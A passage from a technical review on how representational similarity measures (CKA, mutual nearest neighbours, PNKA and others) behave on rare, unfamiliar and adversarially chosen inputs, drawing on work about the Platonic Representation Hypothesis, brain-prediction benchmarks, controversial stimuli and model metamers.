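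Some same-modality pairs are also more stable than others. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports neighbour scores for collections of 256 to 16,384 images. Across ten pairs of vision models, the typical rate of decline implies that the score fell by more than half as the collection grew. Language models that differed only in their random starting weights showed almost no decline. For images and text, the median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

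When k was always 1% of the inputs, agreement between images and text stayed about the same as the collection grew. The score with 150,000 neighbours per image in a collection of 15 million was close to the score with ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Both put dogs near other dogs, but they may disagree about which dogs are most alike.

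One of their measurements suggests that disagreement about details within a category can't be the whole explanation. For each model, they ranked all pairs of images by distance, then correlated the rankings between models, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Across all images in a sample of ImageNet, the correlation between vision and text models was 51–58% of the correlation between vision models. Within single categories, the figure was 77–85%.

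### Correcting for chance

Some of the similarity in a high score may be due to chance. If someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, the expected value of linear CKA is

√(D₁ D₂) / (n − 1)

where D₁ and D₂ are the two layers' participation ratios, their effective numbers of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each layer, meaningless pairings give a CKA of about 0.10. With 500 effective dimensions they give 0.49. The expected neighbour score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01, however wide the layers are.

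Standard CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data as the number of features grows relative to the number of samples (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). Brain scans are especially prone to this bias because they measure many small volumes of tissue, but usually for only a limited number of images. A debiased version of CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1, corrects the bias.

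Choosing the best layers adds a second source of inflation. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation calibration:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
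2. Shuffle the captions, using the same new order for every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Set a threshold τ that about 5% of these highest scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If the highest CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. A neighbour score of 0.135 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.12.

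Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

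Calibration tests whether two models have more in common than they would by chance, but a guarantee about rare inputs requires them to have nearly everything in common. A neighbour score of 0.12 can be far above chance even when most inputs have no shared neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues also dispute that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, and the researchers found that agreement at this scale reflects broad categories. They interpret the neighbour scores that survive calibration and the global scores that lose their trend as measuring the same coarse overlap.

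Two later papers complicate both interpretations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that comparing local and global measures mixes up two questions: how far apart the inputs are, and whether the measure compares relationships or exact distances. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that the two models' trees share. This score also rose with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

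They then gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed between models. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the average calibrated score fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for spanning trees. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%. So the models agreed much more on which inputs were related than on how closely related they were.

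In October 2026, Shi and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal. In their data, these links made up about 88% of the tree links shared by the vision and language models. The tree score is therefore mostly another nearest-neighbour score and offers little separate evidence of global agreement.

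They also questioned the loss of the trend in CKA. The calibration threshold for the best pair of layers closely follows the layers with the most effective dimensions. If these dimensions grow quickly enough from one model to the next, subtracting the threshold can remove or reverse a trend even though nothing about the representations has changed. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA in four families of language models:

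| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, so their trends are weak evidence in either direction. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

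The neighbour trend is not robust either. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. With the same clipping, the correlation between BLOOMZ model size and the middle-layer neighbour score was 0.84. Without clipping, the correlation was −0.92, and the corresponding CKA trend also reversed.

This dispute is mainly about whether larger models are becoming more alike. It gives no reason to think that current image and text models agree closely on fine distinctions. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse in larger collections at least partly to a change of scale, since a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances there. But short distances are what matter for rare concepts, because distinguishing a hairless dog from other dogs requires more detail than distinguishing dogs from lorries.

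### Less agreement on rarer words

An average score would be less misleading if models agreed as well on rare inputs as on common ones. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested whether they do using English words, whose frequencies are easy to measure. They compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. They took overlapping groups of 500 words, starting with the most common, and computed the neighbour score within each group at k = 10.

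The score fell as the words became rarer. It was well described by

score ≈ a − b/√f

where f is the frequency of the words, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to each pair of models. If one word is 100 times rarer than another, the predicted loss b/√f is ten times as large.

One would expect this pattern if each model estimates a word's representation from the examples in its training data, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Bangachev and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only words that the models process as a single unit, and when they used only nouns, verbs or adjectives. These checks don't rule out the possibility that rarer words have fewer close relatives within a group of 500, which would make their neighbour lists less stable.

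The experiment used only words from a list of the most frequent in English, so it doesn't show what happens with obscure ones. The models had at most four billion parameters, and larger models trained on more text may represent the same words more accurately. Still, a score computed on common words would have overstated the agreement on rarer ones.

### Missing information at a high CKA

CKA can also stay high when a representation has lost information needed for an ordinary task. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed this with BERT, a language model whose layers have 768 neurons. They deleted principal components from its last layer one at a time, starting with those that had the least variance. After each deletion they measured the similarity between the original and what remained. They also measured the accuracy of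 a linear readout trained to tell whether a film review was positive or negative.

To decide when a difference counted as large, they used the average difference between BERT models trained from different random starting weights. These are the points at which each measure reached that threshold:

| Measure | Components deleted | Readout accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
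| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA had changed as much as it does between two training runs, only about 23 of the 768 components were left. The readout had then lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Ding and colleagues summarise the problem as CKA's failure to detect changes outside the top ten principal components.

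The cause is again that CKA weights components by the square of their variance. If one deletes components from a representation and compares the result with the original, then

CKA = √( Σ vᵢ² over the remaining components / Σ vᵢ² over all components )

where vᵢ is the variance of component i. Suppose that the second of 768 components has half the variance of the first, the third has a third of it, and so on. Keeping only the top 23 removes 48% of the total variance, but CKA is still 0.987. The best linear map from the reduced representation to the original would have an R² of only 0.52.

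The same effect appears in unaltered models when images are compared with text. On the ImageNet sample, Koepke and colleagues found that CKA between image and text models was 83–92% as high as between vision models, but RSA was only 51–58% as high. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA between images and text was 0.75 with only those three directions and fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the others. The added directions contained more than noise, since vision models resembled one another along them, and so did language models.

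A measure can be more sensitive to deletions but worse at matching layers across models. Projection-weighted CCA, a version of CCA that gives important directions more weight, crossed the threshold first in the deletion test. But when Ding and colleagues compared BERT models with different starting weights, this measure placed layer seven of one model further from layer seven of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA and, to a lesser extent, Procrustes distance could still match corresponding layers.

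### A low CKA with the same behaviour

CKA can also mislead in the other direction, by giving a low score to representations that differ very little. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied changes to a representation that barely affect a network's behaviour. In one test, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes, they started with two identical representations and moved a single input in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before.

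A difference on a single input can bring CKA close to zero, even when two systems represent every other input identically. Suppose system A represents 1,000 photographs with ten effective dimensions, and system B is a copy of A with one extra neuron that is active for only one photograph. As that neuron's activity grows, the photograph moves away from all the others in B. If the photograph started at a typical distance from the mean, CKA between A and B is about 0.70 when it has moved 18 times that distance, and 0.03 when it has moved 100 times that distance. CKA approaches 0.003 as the activity grows further.

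Any readout that ignores the extra neuron gives the same outputs as before on all 1,000 photographs. The neighbour score is still about 0.999, because the moved photograph keeps its own neighbours and drops out of only about ten other photographs' neighbour lists. A low CKA can therefore come from one extreme input, and is not by itself evidence that two systems have different concepts.

Moving a whole subset of inputs together can have a similar effect. Davari and colleagues also modified several layers of a network until the CKA between them matched values chosen in advance, with little change in the network's behavior. So CKA can be too high, as in the deletion test, or too low, and someone who wants a particular value can often produce it.

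### No single best measure

Switching to another similarity measure helps in some cases, but no measure is best in every case. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on image models, language models and graph models, which process networks of linked items. The comparison covered 14 architectures, seven datasets and six tests. Two tests checked whether models with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four checked whether each measure could detect known differences, such as whether a model had learned from correct or random labels.

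Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for graph models. Jaccard similarity did best for vision. It resembles the mutual kNN score, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half but was not the best in any of the three areas.

Even good measures were only loosely related to how closely the models' predictions agreed. For one vision network trained on 100 ImageNet categories, agreement in the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.30 with CKA and 0.36 with Jaccard similarity. For BERT models judging film reviews, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.54, respectively. The models in each comparison differed only in their random seeds, so a measure might do better on models that differ more.

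In the test closest to concept divergence, Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues, or shortcuts, to the training data and varied how often they indicated the right answer. A model that relies on such a clue can perform well in training without learning the intended concept. They tested whether each measure gave higher scores to pairs of models trained with equally reliable clues than to pairs whose clues differed in reliability.

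For the vision network, CKA separated the groups perfectly, with a score of 1.00. For the BERT models, it scored only 0.38, and the best of the 24 measures scored 0.64. GULP has a guarantee about readouts that holds no matter how rare a concept is. It also scored 1.00 for the vision network, but 0.30 for BERT.

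## Does agreement hold up on unfamiliar inputs?

Two systems usually agree less on unfamiliar inputs, and in several experiments agreement fell gradually as the inputs became less like the ordinary ones. Researchers have tested this with altered photographs and with photographs, sentences and films unlike those used for training or fitting. Some agreement usually remained, but its level on ordinary inputs poorly predicted its level on unfamiliar ones.

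### Scoring one input at a time

An average doesn't show which inputs two systems disagree about. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, gave every input its own score, called pointwise normalized kernel alignment, or PNKA. It starts from the same two tables of similarities as CKA. Row i of each table lists how similar input i is to every input in the collection. If aᵢ is that row in system A's table and bᵢ is the same row in system B's, PNKA is the cosine between them:

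PNKA(i) = (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖)

An input's PNKA score is 1 if it has the same pattern of similarities to the other inputs in both systems. Like CKA, the score does not change when a system's representations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. Inputs with higher PNKA scores tend to have more of the same nearest neighbours in both systems.

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. Networks like these typically have a CKA above 0.9 in the layer just before the output. Most of the 10,000 test images had high PNKA scores too, but about 710 scored below 0.85. The networks' predictions differed most often on the low-scoring images, and most of those images were misclassified.

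These test images came from the same source as the training images. To see what happens with less familiar ones, the researchers altered 10% of the test images and scored the whole set again. The altered images scored lower than the untouched ones, whether or not the alteration was adversarial. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that networks agree on images that are likely under their training distribution and disagree on others. The study covered only a few kinds of network, and only one layer of each.

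PNKA can still understate disagreement about a rare concept, because each score compares an input with the whole collection. The earlier example had two systems with ten common neurons and one rare neuron each. For a typical photograph of a hairless dog, the average squared entry in its row is 10 in system A and 10.62 in system B, where the rare neuron adds the 0.62. PNKA is then √(10/10.62), or 0.97, although the linear map's error on that photograph is 2.49 times V. The rare neuron greatly changes the photograph's similarity to other photographs of hairless dogs, but they make up only one in a thousand of the collection.

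In this example, nearly all other photographs score above 0.9999, so sorting by PNKA would put the hairless animals at the bottom, but a cut-off of 0.85 would miss them. Scores on ordinary images vary much more in real networks, so sorting might miss the hairless animals too.

*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a per-image measure of how much a group of vision models agree. Choosing images by this measure can raise or lower the similarity between vision models and language models. The same two models can therefore get different similarity scores on different sets of natural images.

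### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data

Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity scores on ordinary data predict which models will behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They used 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning.

The models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on misleading pairs, in which the two sentences share words but one doesn't follow from the other. For example, "the dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "the cat chased the dog".

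Ding and colleagues took the model with the highest accuracy on the misleading pairs as a reference. Using only ordinary sentences, they measured the distance between each other model's representation and the reference's, then compared it with the gap in accuracy on the misleading pairs. Models with more distant representations tended to have larger gaps.

They then tried harder cases. One was a group of 100 smaller BERT models that also differed in the seed for pretraining, which they tested on sentences with antonyms and on numerical reasoning. Another was a group of 100 image classifiers, which they tested on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or altered contrast. These are the rank correlations between distance on ordinary data and the gap in accuracy on unfamiliar data, averaged over layers:

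| Unfamiliar data | Procrustes distance | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

For numerical reasoning, the correlations at most layers were not statistically different from zero. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in the harder cases, or that differences from pretraining and from later training are hard to capture with a single distance measure. They also suspect that CKA does poorly because it is insensitive to small components.

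Even for misleading pairs, the rank correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in ranks. The researchers also needed the misleading pairs to choose the reference model, so the experiment doesn't show that someone with only ordinary sentences could identify the models that will fail. Two models with similar accuracy can also give different verdicts. If each is right on half the pairs, they could disagree on every one.

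Part of the problem may be that similarity scores also reflect the inputs themselves. Two nearly identical photographs will have similar representations in almost any network, even an untrained one, which makes unrelated networks look alike. Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, adjusted the scores for this effect. The adjusted scores, computed on ordinary data, correlated more closely with accuracy on unfamiliar data than the original scores did.

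### The same models on different datasets

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the similarity score itself changes from one dataset to another. They compared 64 vision models, which form 2,016 pairs, and computed linear CKA for each pair on each of 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to medical images.

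A pair's score on one dataset often differed from its score on another, especially for pairs with mid-range scores. The ranking of the pairs was more stable. Across all combinations of two datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

Similarity scores can fall on unfamiliar inputs even when they correlate highly with the scores on familiar ones. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on everyday photographs and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on microscope slides. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, although every pair is much less similar on the slides.

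The models' training objective had the largest effect on consistency. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities. Similarities between models trained to name categories and models trained on images with captions were the least consistent. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features transfer poorly to datasets without those categories. But models with different objectives also differed in other ways. For example, only models trained on captions had used the very largest training sets.

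Similarity scores on aircraft photographs and some medical datasets were inconsistent with scores on almost every other dataset. Scores on everyday photographs were therefore least informative about specialised images, which resemble them least.

The link between similarity and accuracy also depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, many pairs of models were accurate despite having dissimilar representations. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, accurate models usually had similar representations. The researchers concluded that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

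*Wild Comparisons* (Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) studied how scores change when the inputs come from a shifted distribution or from only a small part of the training data's range. According to Ciernik and colleagues, it found that the scores can change but the ranking of models stays the same. *TL;DR:Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds on out-of-distribution data*, an informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, found similar stability in image classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs designed to be unlike ImageNet's. The models' alignment scores remained strongly correlated on those photographs, but the correlations were much weaker on random images. The post is weak evidence because it gives little detail about its method.

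A stable ranking helps someone choose which of two models is more like a third, but it doesn't limit how much the chosen model will disagree with the third on the new data.

### Agreement far from the training data

Two networks may agree on inputs very far from their training data because neither extracts much information from them. Envisioning's glossary entry *platonic representation hypothesis* summarises a December 2025 study in which Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models had similar representations of inputs that resembled their training data. On inputs far outside that data, most models' representations collapsed and carried little information.

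*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a related finding by Kang and colleagues. As images or other high-dimensional inputs get further from the training data, a network's output tends towards a constant, which is close to the best prediction a network could make without using its input. They saw this on eight datasets, with different architectures and training losses.

Networks trained on the same data with the same loss share the same best constant prediction, which is the single output that would minimise average training loss if it were given for every input. If both networks fall back on that prediction, they can agree on inputs unlike anything in their training data. Suppose 70% of the training photographs show lorries and 30% show dogs. Given a strange enough input, such as a thermal image of a dog, two classifiers may both assign a probability close to 70% to "lorry" and so both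 label the dog a lorry.

Other networks diverge instead. If a network has an unbounded output and no normalisation layers, its output tends to continue in a straight line beyond the training data. When two such networks have slightly different slopes, their outputs get further apart as inputs move away from that data.

### Predicting neurons in monkeys

An input can differ from the data used to fit a map from a network to a brain, even if the network was trained on many similar inputs. Madan and colleagues studied this case with recordings from seven monkeys shown 8,233 natural images over 109 sessions. Most of the 640 electrodes were in IT, a high-level visual area. The researchers fitted linear maps from eight vision networks to the responses at each electrode.

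They repeated the earlier high-contrast test with hue, saturation, brightness and colour temperature, each time holding out the quarter of the images with the highest values. They compared the results with those for a random quarter, using the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for the noise ceiling.

With ResNet-18's final features, the map's score on images with unusually high hue values was 33% of its score on the random quarter. Across all eight networks and five properties, this share ranged from 20% (a vision transformer on highly saturated images) to 66% (CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, on images with high colour temperature). The scores also fell when the researchers held out the lowest quarter or used earlier layers.

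To test whether distance matters, Madan and colleagues picked an image at random and sorted the others by their similarity to it in ResNet-18. They fitted the map on images from the closest 80% and left out the next 10% as a gap. The map did worse on images between the 90th and 95th percentiles than on held-out images from the closest 80%, and worse still on the most distant 5%.

They also measured how far the test images were, on average, from the closest image used in fitting. The rank correlation between this distance and the map's score was −0.49 for these splits and −0.45 for the splits by hue, contrast and so on. The map therefore tends to predict less well when the test images are farther from those used in fitting, but distance leaves most of the variation unexplained.

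Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, discuss a similar gap between everyday photographs and synthetic images, but not every experiment finds one. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019) compared natural images with four sets of textures generated from them. Models fitted on any one type predicted responses to all five about equally well. V1 is an early visual area whose neurons respond to small patches of an image. The textures reproduced many of the local patterns in the originals, so textures that look strange to a person may contain little that is new to V1 neurons.

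Training directly on neural recordings may also help. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) notes that models trained on natural videos have performed poorly on synthetic stimuli, and presents a model that generalizes to stimulus types outside its training data.

### Familiar television and unfamiliar films

*The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of generalisation by inviting teams to predict the brain activity of four people who had watched television and films in a scanner. The teams could fit their models on 55 hours of the sitcom *Friends* and 10 hours of films. The organisers then tested the models on a new season of *Friends* and two hours of unfamiliar films, and chose the winner by the unfamiliar films alone. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged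 over 1,000 brain regions and the four people.

The organisers' linear model scored 0.20 on *Friends* and 0.09 on the unfamiliar films. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which combined features from text, audio and video networks and averaged the predictions of 1,000 models. It scored 0.3195 on *Friends* and 0.2146 on the unfamiliar films. The winner kept 67% of its correlation on the unfamiliar films, and the linear model kept 45%. Measured by explained variance, the square of the correlation, they kept roughly 45% and 20%.

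The winner's score varied from film to film:

| Test material | Score |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.320 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.260 |
| *Princess Mononoke* (animation) | 0.245 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.232 |
| *World of Tomorrow* (animation) | 0.192 |
| *Planet Earth* (wildlife documentary) | 0.189 |
| Charlie Chaplin (silent film) | 0.169 |

*Planet Earth* scored lower than *Princess Mononoke* even though the films used for fitting included a nature documentary and no animation. For one participant, the system predicted responses to the Chaplin film much better than responses to *Planet Earth*, but for the other three it was the reverse. So it is hard to tell from a film's genre how well a model will do.

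Scotti and Tripathy (2025) point out in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* that the leading teams had very similar scores on the unfamiliar films despite using different architectures. Their own team's system, which placed fourth with a score of 0.209, used only linear operations to map features to brain activity. They attribute the final ranking mostly to how each team averaged its models.

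Scores have risen since the contest. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, report a score of 0.255 on the unfamiliar films, the highest of 27 entries on the public leaderboard on November 10, 2026. Their system combines predictions from several models that process video, sound and text together. Its score is 19% higher than the contest winner's, but well below the 0.3195 that the winner reached on *Friends*.

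The training method may partly explain the gap. Most of these systems learn by minimising squared error, which leads them to predict the average response to a stimulus. *MultiFlow* (2026) cites a hypothesis that this limits how well they generalise, and instead models the whole distribution of possible responses. MultiFlow did well for a single model, coming within 0.003 of the contest winner on *Friends* and within 0.009 of the best combined system on unfamiliar films. These scores don't show that the new training method reduces the gap.

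Synthetic images provide a more extreme test. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, showed 284 synthetic images to eight people who had already viewed thousands of natural scenes in a scanner. The synthetic images included noise, spiral patterns, single words and altered scenes. The researchers fitted linear maps from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to the brain responses to natural scenes.

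The maps predicted responses to new natural scenes better than responses to synthetic images. As with the monkeys, the predictions were worse for images further from those used in fitting. The synthetic images also showed differences between models that had not appeared with natural scenes. Two models can therefore score similarly on ordinary images even when one predicts responses to unfamiliar images much better.

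### Why the scores fall

A brain score can be lower on unfamiliar inputs even when the network and the brain represent those inputs similarly. The responses may be noisier, the test inputs may vary less, or the fitted map may be wrong for them.

Noise could explain some or all of the drop in the Algonauts challenge. D'Ascoli and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling from two films that the participants had watched twice, both available for fitting. Relative to that ceiling, their system's correlation was 0.54, or about 29% of the explainable variance. The organisers withheld the responses to the unfamiliar films, so the team couldn't estimate a separate ceiling for them. A ceiling one third lower for those films would account for the whole drop. This is plausible for the Chaplin film at least, since a silent film gives the brain's auditory areas little to respond to.

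Noise doesn't explain the drop for synthetic images. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues found that the image accounted for about 36–80% of the variance in single responses to synthetic images, compared with 20–60% for natural scenes, so the responses to synthetic images were less noisy. The drop remained after correction for the noise ceiling. Madan and colleagues also corrected for noise.

A less varied test set can lower the score even if the map's errors are no larger. Suppose a neuron's responses to ordinary images have a variance of 16 and the map's errors have a variance of 4, so the map explains 75% of the variance. If the responses to a narrower set of images have a variance of 8, errors of the same size reduce this to 50%. Holding out the most saturated quarter of the images could have this effect, although saturated images may also vary more in other ways.

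The map can fail even when the network has all the information it needs. Suppose a neuron's response is the sum of a shape feature and a colour feature, and the network represents both. In muted photographs, the shape feature has a variance of 1 and the colour feature 0.01. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 gives shape a weight of 1/1.1, or 0.91, and colour 0.01/0.11, or 0.09. The map hardly uses colour, but its squared correlation with the neuron's response is still 0.99.

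In vivid photographs, the colour feature also has a variance of 1. The same map's squared correlation falls to 0.60, although a map fitted on vivid photographs would do almost perfectly. The correlation falls because colour varied too little in the muted photographs for the regression to give it enough weight, not because the network and the neuron have diverged.

Madan and colleagues' experiment does not rule out this explanation. They changed which images they used to fit the map but never retrained the networks, some of which had probably been trained on many vivid, high-contrast photographs. They say they did not examine images unlike the networks' own training images. The synthetic images are harder to interpret, because spiral patterns and coloured noise were probably unlike both the images used to train AlexNet and those used to fit the map.

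One could separate the two explanations by fitting a new map on some of the unfamiliar images and testing it on the rest. If the score recovers, the old map caused the low score. If it stays low, the network probably lacks information that the brain has, or represents it in a form that a linear map can't use.

Comparisons between two networks avoid some of these problems. Kolling and colleagues fitted no map and had no measurement noise, so the lower scores they found for altered images reflect differences between the representations themselves.

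A bad map can matter as much as a difference in representation for someone who wants to use human labels. A readout for "dog" is also fitted on a limited set of photographs. If colour barely varied in that set, the readout may fail to account for colour and misclassify a dog in a vividly coloured photograph, even though the network represents the dog's colour accurately.

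## What happens on inputs chosen to make two systems disagree?

Researchers who search for inputs on which two systems disagree usually find some, even if the systems have a very high similarity score on ordinary inputs. In one experiment, two image classifiers had a CKA of 0.967 on ordinary photographs. The researchers still found images that one classifier represented almost exactly like those photographs and the other represented very differently.

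Most of these searches use the same method and differ mainly in how the researcher defines disagreement. The researcher chooses a number that is large when the systems disagree, starts from an image, and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect that number. The researcher then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the number fastest, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The networks stay fixed throughout.

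### Images that two classifiers name differently

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, searched for images that one classifier puts in one class and another classifier puts in a different class. If the classes are "dog" and "fox", the search maximises the smallest of four numbers:

c(x) = min { p_A(dog), 1 − p_A(fox), p_B(fox), 1 − p_B(dog) }

Here p_A(dog) is the probability, according to classifier A, that image x contains a dog. Suppose A assigns 0.95 to "dog" and 0.10 to "fox", while B assigns 0.20 to "dog" and 0.85 to "fox". The score is then 0.80. If B gave the same answers as A, it would be 0.05. The team started each search from random noise and counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

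If two classifiers label an image differently, at least one of them diverges from the human label. The search for such an image requires no human judgments, so people only need to look at the finished image to decide which classifier is wrong.

The first experiment used nine classifiers of handwritten digits. Golan and colleagues ran 90 searches for each pair of classifiers, one for each ordered pair of different digits. They then showed 720 of the controversial images and 100 ordinary digits to 30 people, and asked them how likely each image was to contain each digit.

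Some of the classifiers had learned only to map images to labels. When the team compared two of these, the controversial images usually looked meaningless to people, so both classifiers were wrong. One label-only classifier had also trained on many non-digit images, but it still classified meaningless patterns as digits. Other classifiers modelled what images of each digit look like. When the team compared one of these with a label-only classifier, the controversial image was almost always a recognisable digit, and people chose the same digit as the classifier that modelled the images.

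A classifier of this kind predicted people's answers best overall, but the label-only classifiers did better on ordinary digits. In a second experiment, with seven classifiers of small photographs and 60 people, the best classifier on the full set of images was also different from the best one on the ordinary photographs. In both experiments, the average answer of the other participants predicted a person's answers better than any classifier did.

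These experiments compared the systems' answers, whereas Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, chose inputs on which models disagreed about representational similarity. They trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks, such as naming objects, identifying faces, and recovering a face's three-dimensional shape and texture from a picture. Participants placed pairs of computer-generated faces on a scale from "identical" to "maximally different". A network's score was the rank correlation between its distances for the face pairs and people's placements of them.

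To choose the faces, the researchers treated each network in turn as if it were the human participant. They compared two correlations with its distances: the one reached by a second training run of the same network, and the highest one reached by any of the other five. If Δ is the first correlation minus the second, the search maximises the average of

−exp(−10 Δ)

over the networks and their layers. A lead of 0.3 for the right network contributes −0.05, a lead of 0.05 contributes −0.61, and a deficit of 0.1 contributes −2.72. The search therefore concentrates on cases where a wrong network fits as well as the right one, or better.

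Thirty people judged each set of faces. With random faces, no network matched people significantly better than all the others. The same was true of pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different, although all six networks came close to the noise ceiling on that set. With the controversial faces, the network that recovered shape and texture matched people significantly better than each of the other five, and a second controversial set gave the same result.

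That network had an advantage because it had learned to reverse the same software that generated the faces. But this doesn't explain why the other two sets showed no difference, since the same software generated those faces too. The controversial faces weren't bizarre either, because the search kept every dimension of shape and texture within two standard deviations of the average face.

### Different images with the same representation

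Two inputs are metamers for a system if they differ physically but produce the same response in it. Two lights with different spectra, for example, can look identical to people because they have the same effect on the eye's three kinds of colour sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for metamers of neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them:

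1. Record the network's activity m(x) at one layer for an ordinary photograph x, such as a picture of a dog.
2. Start with an image x′ of random noise, and adjust its pixels to minimise ‖m(x′) − m(x)‖ / ‖m(x)‖.
3. Keep the result only if its activity matches the original's far better than the activities of two random photographs match each other, and the network puts both images in the same class.
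4. Show the result to people and ask them which of 16 categories it belongs to.

If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore when they recognise a dog, people should see a dog in the finished image.

For all ten standard vision networks in the main tests, people recognised fewer metamers from later layers. With metamers from the last layers, they did little better than chance (1 in 16), and many of these images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

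This test covers every readout of a layer at once. The layer's activity is almost the same for the noise as for the photograph, so any readout must return almost the same value for both, unless its weights are large enough to magnify the small difference. A "dog" readout that correctly detects a dog in the photograph by a clear margin will therefore normally detect one in the noise too.

High brain scores did not prevent networks from producing metamers that people failed to recognise. The first five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on Brain-Score's neural benchmark at the time of the experiments. Across 26 vision networks, the share of metamers that people recognised did not correlate significantly with the brain score for any of four visual areas, although measurement noise would have allowed a correlation of up to 0.92 in IT. Networks with similar brain scores also differed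 greatly in how recognisable their metamers were.

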